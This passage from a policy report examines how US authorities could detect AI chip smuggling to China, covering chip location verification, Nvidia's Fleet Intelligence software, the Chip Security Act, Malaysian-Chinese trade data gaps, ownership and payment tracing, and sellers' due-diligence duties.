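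BIS could partly close this gap by setting a deadline for a chip's first reply. If a buyer took delivery of 5,000 chips and none had replied within 60 days, BIS would have a reason to ask where they were. BIS would need a central registry of which chips should be at which site. A deadline would also have made the alleged deception in the Super Micro case much harder, because a dummy server with a genuine label has no working chip to sign a reply.

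Chips that owners have switched off also send no signals. A chip that sends no signals may be on its way to Shenzhen, but it may also be faulty, in storage or held until a new building gets electricity.

Operators can also manipulate the readings. Avellar and Grunewald warn that interfering with the network can make a chip appear closer or further away than it is, and that an attacker who took control of a landmark server could falsify its measurements. They recommend placing many servers near countries with a high risk of diversion and registering each chip at a particular site. A false reading would then have to match several measurements and the registry. These precautions make deception harder but cannot rule it out, so physical inspections would still be necessary.

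### What Nvidia has built

Nvidia announced its own location software in December 2025. The company stressed that the software had no "kill switch" for disabling a chip remotely, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported. The software, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system works. Customers install a program on their servers, and anyone can examine its source code. The program reads data about the chips without changing their settings and sends the data to an Nvidia cloud service. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system uses this data and communication delays to assess where chips are.

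Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it offers cryptographic attestation only for the newer two. Its evidence about a Hopper chip's identity is therefore weaker, yet Epoch AI assumes that most of the chips smuggled to China in 2024 were Hoppers.

The software was optional for customers at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. Nvidia announced this three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate.

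Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips by then, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is well under half of Epoch AI's median estimate for the chips smuggled to China in 2025 alone. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it has not announced a penalty for neoclouds that refuse the software. According to TecnoAndroid, it also has not given a start date or explained exactly how it will verify locations during government audits.

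The requirement will probably do more to help honest operators than to catch smugglers directly. It gives a legitimate data centre a cheap way to show BIS that its chips are in place, so inspectors can concentrate on companies that cannot. A front company that sends its servers straight to China will never install the software. It could also avoid the requirement by calling itself something other than a neocloud, unless Nvidia defines the term broadly.

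Nvidia also receives the data, and it would lose sales by reporting a problem, as would a server maker that inspects its own customers. BIS would have more reason to trust the system if it could see the results directly or run some landmark servers of its own.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would replace Nvidia's voluntary promise with a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version unanimously in March 2026.

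The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. The requirement seems to apply when chips move, so it might not cover chips that are already in foreign data centres and stay there.

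Delay-based verification would satisfy the bill, but so would some methods that need no signal from the chip. The bill's definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, and it names periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists attestations by companies. Commerce would need to choose only one of these options.

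The Act's effect therefore depends heavily on what Commerce chooses. Formal statements from buyers would add little, because smugglers can lie in them, as prosecutors say happened with the Thai orders. Periodic audits would be better, but Rehman notes that the bill does not require them to be random or at short notice, so operators could prepare for them.

The committee also gave Commerce more time than the original bill did. The last column assumes that the Act becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines unchanged.

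| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Require companies to report failures and tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms that Commerce considers appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

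These are maximum periods, so Commerce could act sooner. If it waited until December 2027, an exporter could ship another year's chips without any mechanism.

### Where the bill stood on 5 December 2026

Congressional leaders plan to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Maggie Eastland reports for Bloomberg that Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include it, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would limit the chips companies can sell to China. People familiar with the talks told her that the bills had undergone "minimal changes".

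By 5 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it. Senate Majority Leader John Thune had taken the first procedural step on 3 December, filing to limit debate on a shell bill that would carry government funding and possibly the defence bill. According to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026), Thune said the text might come out that weekend, with votes expected the following week.

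Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, which put pressure on both parties to agree. Democrats wanted to restrict military action against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits*. This was the main obstacle, because President Trump would have to sign the bill and might not accept the restriction.

The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act is likely to become law if it stays in the bill. It could still be removed. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, taken out of the defence bill. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

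### The case for and against a mandate

Supporters argue that sellers cannot keep track of chips by themselves, and Huang's testimony at the Senate hearing on 3 December partly supports them. He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips to China and blamed a supply chain that ran to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sale list after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. A signed reply from a chip would give Nvidia information that does not depend on resellers' honesty, although a customer that blocks inspectors could also disconnect its chips.

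The House select committee on China recommended the bill as a response to smuggling, and the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* endorsed it for the same reason. Some companies have signed a letter supporting it, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. One of them, GeoComply, sells location-checking technology, so it knows the subject well but could profit from a mandate.

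The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposes the bill. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026), its president rejected mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". In a joint letter, CCIA and other industry groups asked Congress not to write any requirement into law until industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's technical standards body, had evaluated the options.

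Whether the technology is feasible depends on what Congress expects it to do. The H100 prototype and Fleet Intelligence suggest that Nvidia can check which country a cooperative customer's chips are in. Neither shows that the system would withstand a well-funded smuggler, so the association's concern about testing is reasonable. Its objection is weaker against the committee's text, which lets Commerce choose inventories or audits if on-chip methods are not ready.

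Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this", Newsroom America reports. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical, but his account is more believable because Nvidia announced less than three weeks later that it would make its tracking software compulsory for some customers.

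Opponents also worry that foreign customers would see the chips as tools of American surveillance. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a DQIndia article, argues that the law would make other countries doubt the reliability of American AI technology. It recommends giving BIS more money and staff instead. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials have already warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible "backdoors", or hidden ways into a chip.

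How much a customer reveals depends on the design. A signed reply to a landmark server shows that a particular chip is switched on and roughly how far away it is. It need not reveal anything about the customer's data or the model running on the chip. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the chips' performance, and it sends the information it collects to an American company. A law limited to signed replies would give customers less to fear. Independent experts could also check the firmware, which would help reassure foreign governments that it did nothing else.

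Remote shutdown would be much more intrusive than location verification. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches would give hackers a way into its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). That objection does not apply directly to location verification, which needs no such switch, but a smuggled chip would keep working after it stopped responding to location checks. Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and a check of that licence before a chip could connect. That would give the government more control over smuggled chips, but it would also make a software fault or a stolen credential more dangerous for legitimate users.

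### What happens after an alert

Under the committee's text, companies would have to alert BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that nobody had diverted a chip, or when they found evidence of tampering. They would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Nvidia currently receives the data from Fleet Intelligence and has said it plans to use the system to verify locations during BIS audits.

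BIS would then have to tell diverted chips from faulty ones. At the replacement rate of the supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 4,500 of every million chips would stop sending signals each year because of faults. If smugglers also took 1,000 installed chips, they would have fewer than one in five of the chips that stopped sending signals.

The pattern of failures would be more informative than the total. A data centre with 5,000 chips should lose about two a month to faults. If 500 stopped responding in a week and did not resume, chip faults would be an unlikely cause. BIS would need to rule out a power cut or network failure, which it could often do by asking whether the site's other equipment had also gone offline.

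Suppose those 500 chips were registered in Johor. BIS would look up who sold them, whether the sale had a licence and what else the operator had on order. It should ask the Justice Department and Homeland Security Investigations whether they were already pursuing the company before contacting the operator, because contact might warn a suspect. It could send "is informed" letters to stop suppliers from shipping more. Then an official or an accredited auditor would visit the site.

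If the chips were missing, BIS could open a civil case or refer it to the Justice Department for a criminal one. It could also ask Malaysian officials whether anyone had notified them of plans to move the chips out of the country, as Malaysian law requires. Investigators would still need shipping records, payment records or witnesses to show where the chips had gone.

The committee's reporting provision requires companies to report but sets no deadline for BIS to respond. Commerce should add one to its own rules, because its inspector general found overdue checks. If a company took 30 days to examine its equipment and BIS took another 30 to arrange a visit, the chips could have been gone for two months by the time officials arrived.

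## Finding diversion in trade, financial and company records

A smuggler who never connects a chip to a network still has to buy it, pay for it and ship it. Each step usually leaves a record, but different organisations hold these records, and most records cover only one stage of the chip's journey.

Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files details of the shipment in the Automated Export System. The filing names the exporter, the buyer and any middleman abroad, and gives the goods' classification, quantity, value and destination. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, Customs and Border Protection and the Census Bureau can all use these filings. The filings contain no serial numbers, so officials cannot use them to track a particular server. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China produces no filing, because neither trip starts in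 the United States.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export filings | BIS, Customs and Border Protection, Census Bureau | Goods leaving the United States and their stated buyer | Re-exports; goods under a false description |
| Licence files | BIS | Who the buyer claimed to be and its stated plans | Anyone who never applied |
| Foreign customs data | Foreign governments; data firms for some countries | Re-exports | Goods under a false description; often company names |
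| Company registers | Governments; data firms | Directors, shareholders, addresses | People who control a company through someone else |
| Suspicious activity reports | The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) | Who paid whom, and why a bank was worried | Payments outside the US banking system; often the goods |
| Sales records | Chip designers, server builders, resellers | Serial numbers and the immediate buyer | Later resales |

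Sellers' records can help trace diverted chips. In November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, confirmed that it had made a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre. It used the serial numbers to trace the rack to a Malaysian customer, which had received it as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Financing documents linked the rack to a Shanghai facility associated with Alice Huang of Megaspeed. Gigabyte said it had the export permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. But it still had to ask the customer what happened next, and it could trace the rack only because somebody had already found it in China.

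Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking exported chips at random and following the paperwork for each. An auditor would compare the licence and invoice with the export filing, then with the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's logs. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because smugglers can forge documents and the trail is hard to follow once a foreign reseller owns the chips. They would use it mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to banned customers.

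### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese figures

A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear in official statistics as both a Malaysian export and a Chinese import. Economists call such paired figures mirror statistics. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026), Epoch AI's Isabel Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of corresponding exports that Malaysia recorded.

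A smuggled server could leave Kuala Lumpur under a false description and enter China declared as a server, because the smuggler has more reason to lie than the buyer. The smuggler in Malaysia wants to avoid attention from officials and the American supplier, and since July 2025 has also needed a permit. The buyer in China has less to hide because, as Epoch AI notes, selling restricted chips is not illegal there.

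On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with advanced chips, worth about $12.2 million, in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The servers were in transit from one Asian country to another and had been declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. It would take about 260 shipments of that size to reach $3.2 billion, or five every two weeks for two years. That is a lot, but the front company in the Super Micro case allegedly sent about a sixth of that value to China in about three weeks.

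Part of the gap could also have innocent explanations. Import figures usually include freight and insurance costs, which export figures leave out. If those costs added 10 per cent, they would explain only $0.06 billion of the gap. Goods that left in December and arrived in January would be recorded in different years, but this would matter little over two years.

Shipments through a third place could explain much more. Statisticians generally attribute imports to the country that made the goods, and exports to the last destination the exporter knew of. If a Malaysian factory sold servers to a Hong Kong trader who sent them to Shenzhen, Malaysia would record exports to Hong Kong and China would record imports from Malaysia, without anyone making a false declaration. An analyst could test this by looking for the missing servers in Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore. The same convention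 can also hide smuggling, because a Taiwanese-built server that passed through Malaysia should appear in China's figures as Taiwanese.

The missing servers may also have been legal to sell to China. Customs codes for computers do not distinguish servers with restricted chips from other servers. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China until April 2025, and Epoch AI puts China's imports of it up to then at almost $18 billion. Less than a fifth of those chips could account for the whole gap if they travelled in servers from Malaysia that the two countries recorded differently. If monthly figures showed that the gap stayed wide during the H20 restrictions of April to July 2025, new legal shipments would be a poor explanation for it.

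In the Super Micro case, servers cost about $31,000 per chip. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips. With the mix of models that Epoch AI assumes for that case, they would be equivalent to about 180,000 H100s, a little over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. If importers declared the higher black-market prices, the number of chips would fall to between 50,000 and 70,000. Prosecutors and journalists may have already counted some of these chips, so adding the gap to the known cases could count them twice.

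Smuggling could also be much larger than the gap. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, alleging that a network of companies in Singapore and Malaysia helped move about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion to China. Reuters could not verify this. If true, more than half of those chips must have entered China by another route or under another description.

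The $3.2 billion gap therefore justifies investigating the Malaysian route, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much smugglers moved along it.

### Finding the companies behind the figures

National trade totals do not name companies, so a surge in exports does not by itself identify anyone to investigate. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia was building data centres at the time, and buyers were rushing to beat the AI Diffusion Rule, which could account for some or all of the increase.

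Records of individual shipments can help reveal diversion. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative group, used trade data to find six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060 to two Chinese companies. The group's report on them, *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), follows one trail through a Vietnamese company to a similarly named company in Suzhou.

C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS (2026) counted only chips that the documents named, which helps explain why its total is about 0.4 per cent of the Malaysian gap. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips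 on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls. Some records of expensive shipments gave no weight or freight cost, and some gave suspiciously round values. But Vietnam has factories that test chips, so a shipment from Taiwan to Vietnam can be ordinary.

C4ADS also worked backwards from the chips' users to their suppliers. Chinese government records showed that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often a small item in a large contract with a little-known supplier. The supplier's name matters more to an investigator than the chips themselves, because the same company may sell to many other buyers.

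Trade records are most useful when someone can compare them with a count of the chips on site. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's inspections found servers holding only about 86,000, according to the Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI used. The difference of about 50,000 is more than a third of the total. Some of those chips may have been in storage or awaiting installation, which the company could prove by showing them to inspectors.

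### Tracing the owner

When an unknown company orders thousands of chips, investigators usually start with a company register. They look up the company's shareholders, then who owns those shareholders, and so on until they reach a person, a government or a company with no parent. Directors and addresses can reveal links that shareholdings do not. If three new buyers in different countries share a director with a company on the Entity List, BIS has a reason to ask who is paying them.

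A Chinese company's registration code identifies it more reliably than its English name, which may be informal and which several companies can share. WireScreen, which sells ownership data on more than 20 million Chinese businesses, uses these codes to connect owners with their companies and to flag those on American lists.

Tracing a company's owners does not always establish who controls it, as Megaspeed's case shows. 7Road, its former Chinese parent, sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang, according to Thairath Online. That company then sold it to Swiftdata, its present owner. Swiftdata's ownership appears to lead to a Singaporean businessman, but C4ADS believes Huang may still be in charge of Megaspeed, Tom's Hardware reports. A conference identified her as Megaspeed's chairwoman as recently as 2025, and she is a director of a Hong Kong company that bought networking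 parts from Megaspeed's Indonesian business.

Even if Huang controls Megaspeed, that would not prove a breach of the headquarters rule, because a Chinese citizen can own a company run from Singapore. BIS would need evidence that a company in China was the real parent, such as an agreement giving it the shares or the right to appoint directors.

### Following the money

Payments can provide some of that evidence. Suppose a new Singaporean company with one local director and almost no capital orders $50 million of servers. The seller receives the money from a bank in Singapore, but two days earlier a company in Shenzhen sent the buyer $51 million. The company register would show a Singaporean buyer, but the bank records would suggest that it was buying for someone else and keeping $1 million as its fee.

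The transfer would not prove who owned the buyer, because it could be a customer's deposit or a loan. Investigators would also want to see any loan agreement and check who received the profits. But the transfer would be strong evidence against a claim that the servers were for the buyer's own use. In the Gatekeeper case, for example, wire transfers from China contradicted Hsu's claim that the user was American.

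US banks generally have to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN within 30 days if they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. In November 2023 FinCEN and BIS asked banks to add a standard phrase to any report about possible evasion of export controls, so that officials could find those reports. FinCEN can also ask thousands of banks to search for accounts belonging to named suspects in a money-laundering investigation. The banks have two weeks to answer.

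Many dollar payments between foreign companies pass through a bank in New York, which gives FinCEN information about deals that never involve an American port. But that bank may see only the parties' names and the amount. A smuggler can avoid it by paying in yuan, or by moving money between two accounts at the same Hong Kong bank.

### BIS's own systems

A BIS analyst looking into one buyer may have to combine all these sources. In 2022 CSIS found that analysts relied heavily on Google searches and Excel spreadsheets, and recommended spending an extra $25 million a year for five years on better technology. In December 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which was examining how American chips reached Russian weapons, also found that BIS was short of money and modern technology. The staff's report said BIS relied too much on companies to police themselves.

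BIS had not solved the problem by mid-2026. In July, Avellar and Grunewald still listed outdated technology among BIS's main difficulties, and said the $450 million the administration had requested for fiscal 2027 would not fully close the resource gap. The inspector general also complained about the case system. Even so, the government says monitoring led BIS to Megaspeed in 2024.

Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where companies would upload licences, invoices and inventory lists, and language models would check them for contradictions. This could save analysts a great deal of reading, but it would also produce false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one record in a hundred, BIS would get 10,000 false leads from a million records, more than five times the number of end-use checks it completed in fiscal 2025.

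### A registry of chips

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* argued in June 2025 that existing laws make detailed data on chip smuggling hard to collect. The largest gap in the data is the lack of any record of who now holds each chip, which a central registry would fill. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a list of serial numbers and owners. For inspections, the list would also need to include each chip's location, and ideally the public key matching its private key.

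The manufacturer would register each chip when selling it. Each later seller would report the next owner, and owners would report chips that they moved, scrapped or lost. BIS could then give inspectors a list of the chips that should be in a building and choose chips for return requests. It could also spot contradictions, such as two companies claiming the same chip, or a reseller with no warehouse that reported buying 5,000 chips but selling only 3,000.

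In the case of Gigabyte's rack, a registry could have shown BIS at once who was supposed to have the rack and whether the Malaysian customer had reported selling it. But if the customer had kept reporting that the rack was in Malaysia, the registry would not have shown that it was in Shanghai. Someone would still have had to inspect the site or check the chips' signals.

Storing the data would be cheap, since an ordinary database can handle the 50 million entries needed if ten million chips each changed hands five times. Keeping the entries accurate would cost much more. If owners made honest mistakes about 1 per cent of the chips, 100,000 entries would be wrong, and investigators would have to separate those from the deliberately false ones.

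Confidentiality is a more serious objection. The registry would reveal Nvidia's customers and how much computing power each one has, which competitors would like to know. It would also show foreign spies where the world's AI data centres are. BIS could reduce the damage from a leak by letting each auditor see only the entries for the sites it was inspecting.

Foreign owners might also refuse to report. Avellar and Grunewald accept that including re-exports would require cooperation from other governments, and that some may not give it. BIS could require reports as a condition of new licences, but it would have less leverage over owners whose chips are already abroad. The Rakyat Post reports that Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its checks on them. That suggests some governments would support a registry if they could use it too.

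BIS could start by requiring serial numbers in the monthly reports that exempt American companies must file under the November 2026 rule, though this would not cover the small resellers that smugglers prefer.

### Legal limits on sharing

The law restricts public disclosure much more than sharing between agencies. Licence applications and export filings are confidential, and Commerce can publish them only if it decides the national interest requires it. But the Export Control Reform Act directs agencies to share information relevant to enforcement with one another, as far as they can without exposing intelligence sources or investigations. An agency that withholds a useful licence file from another is therefore more likely to be acting out of habit than because the law forbids sharing.

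Bank reports have tighter limits on disclosure. FinCEN can share suspicious activity reports with BIS agents, but neither the bank nor the government may tip off the person concerned. Agents generally use a report as a lead and then subpoena the underlying account records, which they can show in court. Agents also cannot tell a chip seller that a bank has reported one of the seller's customers, but BIS could instead send the seller an "is informed" letter without explaining why.

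Classified information is the hardest to use. An intelligence agency can limit who sees a report and forbid sharing it without permission, which is one reason for proposals to place intelligence officers inside BIS. BIS can rely on secret evidence to put a company on the Entity List, but a criminal defendant has a right to information that would help the defence. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let prosecutors hand over a summary instead of the original. If the judge decides a summary would be unfair and the agency will not release more, prosecutors may have to drop the charge.

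Agents can often avoid this problem by using the secret report only to decide where to look. If an intercepted call mentions a warehouse in Johor, BIS can ask suppliers for records of sales to that address and build the case from invoices. It may also need Malaysia's customs records, and Malaysian officials will find the right ones faster if BIS can give them a company's name. Someone in Washington therefore has to clear the name for release before the goods move on.

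## What sellers must check and what insiders can report

Employees of chip sellers often see signs of diversion before any agency does. A salesperson may learn that a buyer has no data centre, and a warehouse worker may see someone peeling off labels. US law requires sellers to look into such signs before shipping. Employees can report them to BIS, but BIS has no programme to pay them for doing so.

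### What it means to "know"

Until November 2026, a seller generally needed no licence to ship AI chips to Malaysia unless it knew they were going on to China or to a Chinese-headquartered company. The seller's knowledge still affects whether a sale is legal when the chips go to a country outside the licensing requirement, or to a buyer inside the United States who plans to smuggle them out.

Under the EAR, a seller "knows" something if it is certain of it or aware of a "high probability" that it is true. NYU Compliance & Enforcement dates this standard to 1996. BIS can infer awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided facts it could have learned. BIS calls the avoidance "self-blinding". Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will do with the goods.

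The standard depends on what the seller was actually aware of, so it is more lenient towards careless sellers than cynical ones. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed judging sellers by what a "reasonable person" would have known, and replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". It never adopted the proposal.

Companies have only recently had to take the standard seriously. The Cadence settlement of July 2025 was the first significant corporate case based on awareness of a high probability, according to the export lawyer Michael Huneke in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* (2025).

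Suppose a reseller in Kuala Lumpur orders 500 H100 servers for delivery to its own premises. Each server has eight chips and draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so together they need up to about 5 megawatts before cooling. The building has a 200-kilowatt supply, enough for 20 servers.

Resellers buy goods for other people, so the order does not prove that this one is a smuggler. But at least 480 of the servers can only be used somewhere else, so the seller should ask where. If the reseller names a data centre in Johor, which confirms that it has the power and is expecting the servers, the seller has a good answer. If the reseller refuses to name anyone and the money comes from Shenzhen, a seller that ships anyway will struggle to deny that it was aware of a high probability of diversion. If a manager suspects the truth and tells staff not to ask, BIS can treat that as knowledge too.

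A seller that never found out how small the building was has a better defence, because carelessness alone does not count as knowledge. But that defence has become less believable since May 2025, when BIS told sellers to check for this problem.

### The red flags

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags, most of which can have an innocent explanation.

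| Red flag | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022 | It is a new AI company |
| Its purchases rose sharply after October 2022 | Demand for AI rose |
| It gives only a home address, for more chips than one person would use | It has not rented an office yet |
| It has little online presence, or its website differs between languages | It is small, or the translation is poor |
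| The installation site or the headquarters of its ultimate parent is unknown | It has not chosen a site |
| The named recipient is a freight forwarder, mail centre or other business with little use for chips | The forwarder is only handling delivery |
| Its address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list | Both rent space in a large building |
| The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | The address is only its registered office |
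| The buyer is in a country for which the chips need a licence | The seller has a licence |
| The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | It is still under construction |
| A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | It keeps poor records |

A flag that fits most customers does little to help a seller identify fronts. One such flag is that a customer bought no AI chips before October 2022, when the chip controls began. ChatGPT appeared a month later, and many honest companies have bought their first AI chips since then. Suppose that 2 per cent of a seller's new customers are fronts, and that this flag fits 90 per cent of the fronts and 70 per cent of the honest customers. The flag then raises the chance that a customer is a front from 2 per cent to only 2.6 per cent. Now suppose that 30 per cent of fronts, but only 1 per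 cent of honest customers, give a virtual office as the end user's address. That flag raises the chance from 2 per cent to 38 per cent.

Several red flags together are more telling than one. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes the charges against two people who ran ALX Solutions, a Californian company set up 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips ALX sold. ALX allegedly named freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia as its final customers and received payments from companies in China and Hong Kong that were not due to receive any goods. In another case, prosecutors allege that four people bought chips for China through Janford Realtor, a Florida company, using fake contracts with users in Malaysia and Thailand. Sellers therefore need to question American buyers as well as foreign ones.

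Sellers need to screen addresses as well as names, because BIS began adding addresses without names to the Entity List in June 2024. An affiliate of Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, shipped to a listed address eight times that year without a licence. Mondaq (2026) reports that this was one of several failings behind the company's $1 million settlement.

The guidance also recommends that sellers find out when a new customer was founded and who owns it, and get a signed statement of what the chips are for. The data centre should confirm in writing that it can run the servers, and BIS suggests that sellers visit it or send an independent auditor. These checks are not compulsory in themselves, but ignoring a published red flag gives investigators useful evidence that the seller chose not to find out more.

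One of the guidance's benchmarks already looks out of date. BIS recommends extra scrutiny of data centres that can run at least 10 megawatts of servers, enough for about 8,000 H100s. The November 2026 limit on computing for Chinese companies is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which need only about 1 megawatt. A seller that examined only the larger sites would miss many that could now require a licence.

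### Checking customers more thoroughly

Most sellers collect a customer's name, address, founding date, declared affiliations and accounts, and some compare these with a company register. Avellar and Grunewald propose an enhanced know-your-customer check for sales that BIS defines as high-risk. The seller would also collect the names of directors and major shareholders, each owner's percentage stake, and the data centre's location. It would screen all of these against the US restricted lists, probably with commercial software, and file a standard form with BIS.

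This could expose a Chinese owner two or three companies up the chain, but like any search of ownership records, it would miss someone who controls the buyer but has registered it in a friend's name. Because the check happens before the sale, it also cannot show what the buyer does afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as medium.

A phone call can sometimes do as much. The first Thai order collapsed after the chip's manufacturer could not confirm the customer. But no customer check will work if the seller's managers are part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege happened at Super Micro.

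For that reason, Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that accredited auditors review whether sellers did their checks properly. Sellers would have to report on any customer that bought more than a set number of chips in a year. A seller that wanted to avoid scrutiny could leave a customer out, so BIS would compare the reports with licences and export filings. The comparison could also catch a buyer that split a large order among several sellers, each of which would see only its own part.

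### Why sellers may prefer not to ask

The original seller is usually not liable for what a reseller does later. But the seller may not go ahead with a transaction if it knows that a violation has occurred, so it cannot knowingly repair diverted servers. A diversion the seller knows about is also a red flag if the same customer orders again.

Sellers have a financial reason to accept doubtful orders. Suppose a server builder would earn $10 million on a $100 million order and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the buyer will divert it. If BIS could prove the seller's knowledge in one in ten such diversions, the chance of a penalty would be 3 per cent. The maximum civil penalty is $200 million, so the expected cost is $6 million and the sale is still profitable for the seller, who does not count the damage to US security.

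A seller that inquires further can end up worse off. It spends money, it may lose the sale to a competitor that asks fewer questions, and anything suspicious it finds becomes evidence that it knew. The ban on self-blinding is meant to remove the advantage of ignorance, but investigators have to prove that the seller avoided the facts on purpose.

The November 2026 rule's presumption of knowledge handles this better for data centres, because a seller whose questions go unanswered must resolve the doubt before shipping. BIS could apply the same presumption when a reseller refuses to name the next buyer. Honest resellers would object, because a manufacturer that learns their customers' names could sell to those customers directly. They might accept the change if they could give the names to BIS or an auditor instead.

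### How TSMC made dies for Huawei

Chip factories face a harder version of the same problem, because a customer can lie about the product as well as about who it is for. The Chinese technology company Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC could not make advanced chips for it without a licence. Huawei used front companies to get them anyway. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief* puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that are packaged into chips.

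Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* identifies Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as the intermediary. Sophgo ordered the dies from TSMC, but they were for Huawei's Ascend AI processors. An independent firm exposed the scheme when it took a Huawei chip apart and recognised TSMC's work.

According to the institute, the dies were enough for more than a million Ascend 910C processors. On paper, a 910C has roughly four fifths of an H100's processing power, so a million of them would have more than all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Huawei would also have needed scarce high-bandwidth memory to finish them. Checks on resellers would not have caught this, because nobody diverted a finished American chip.

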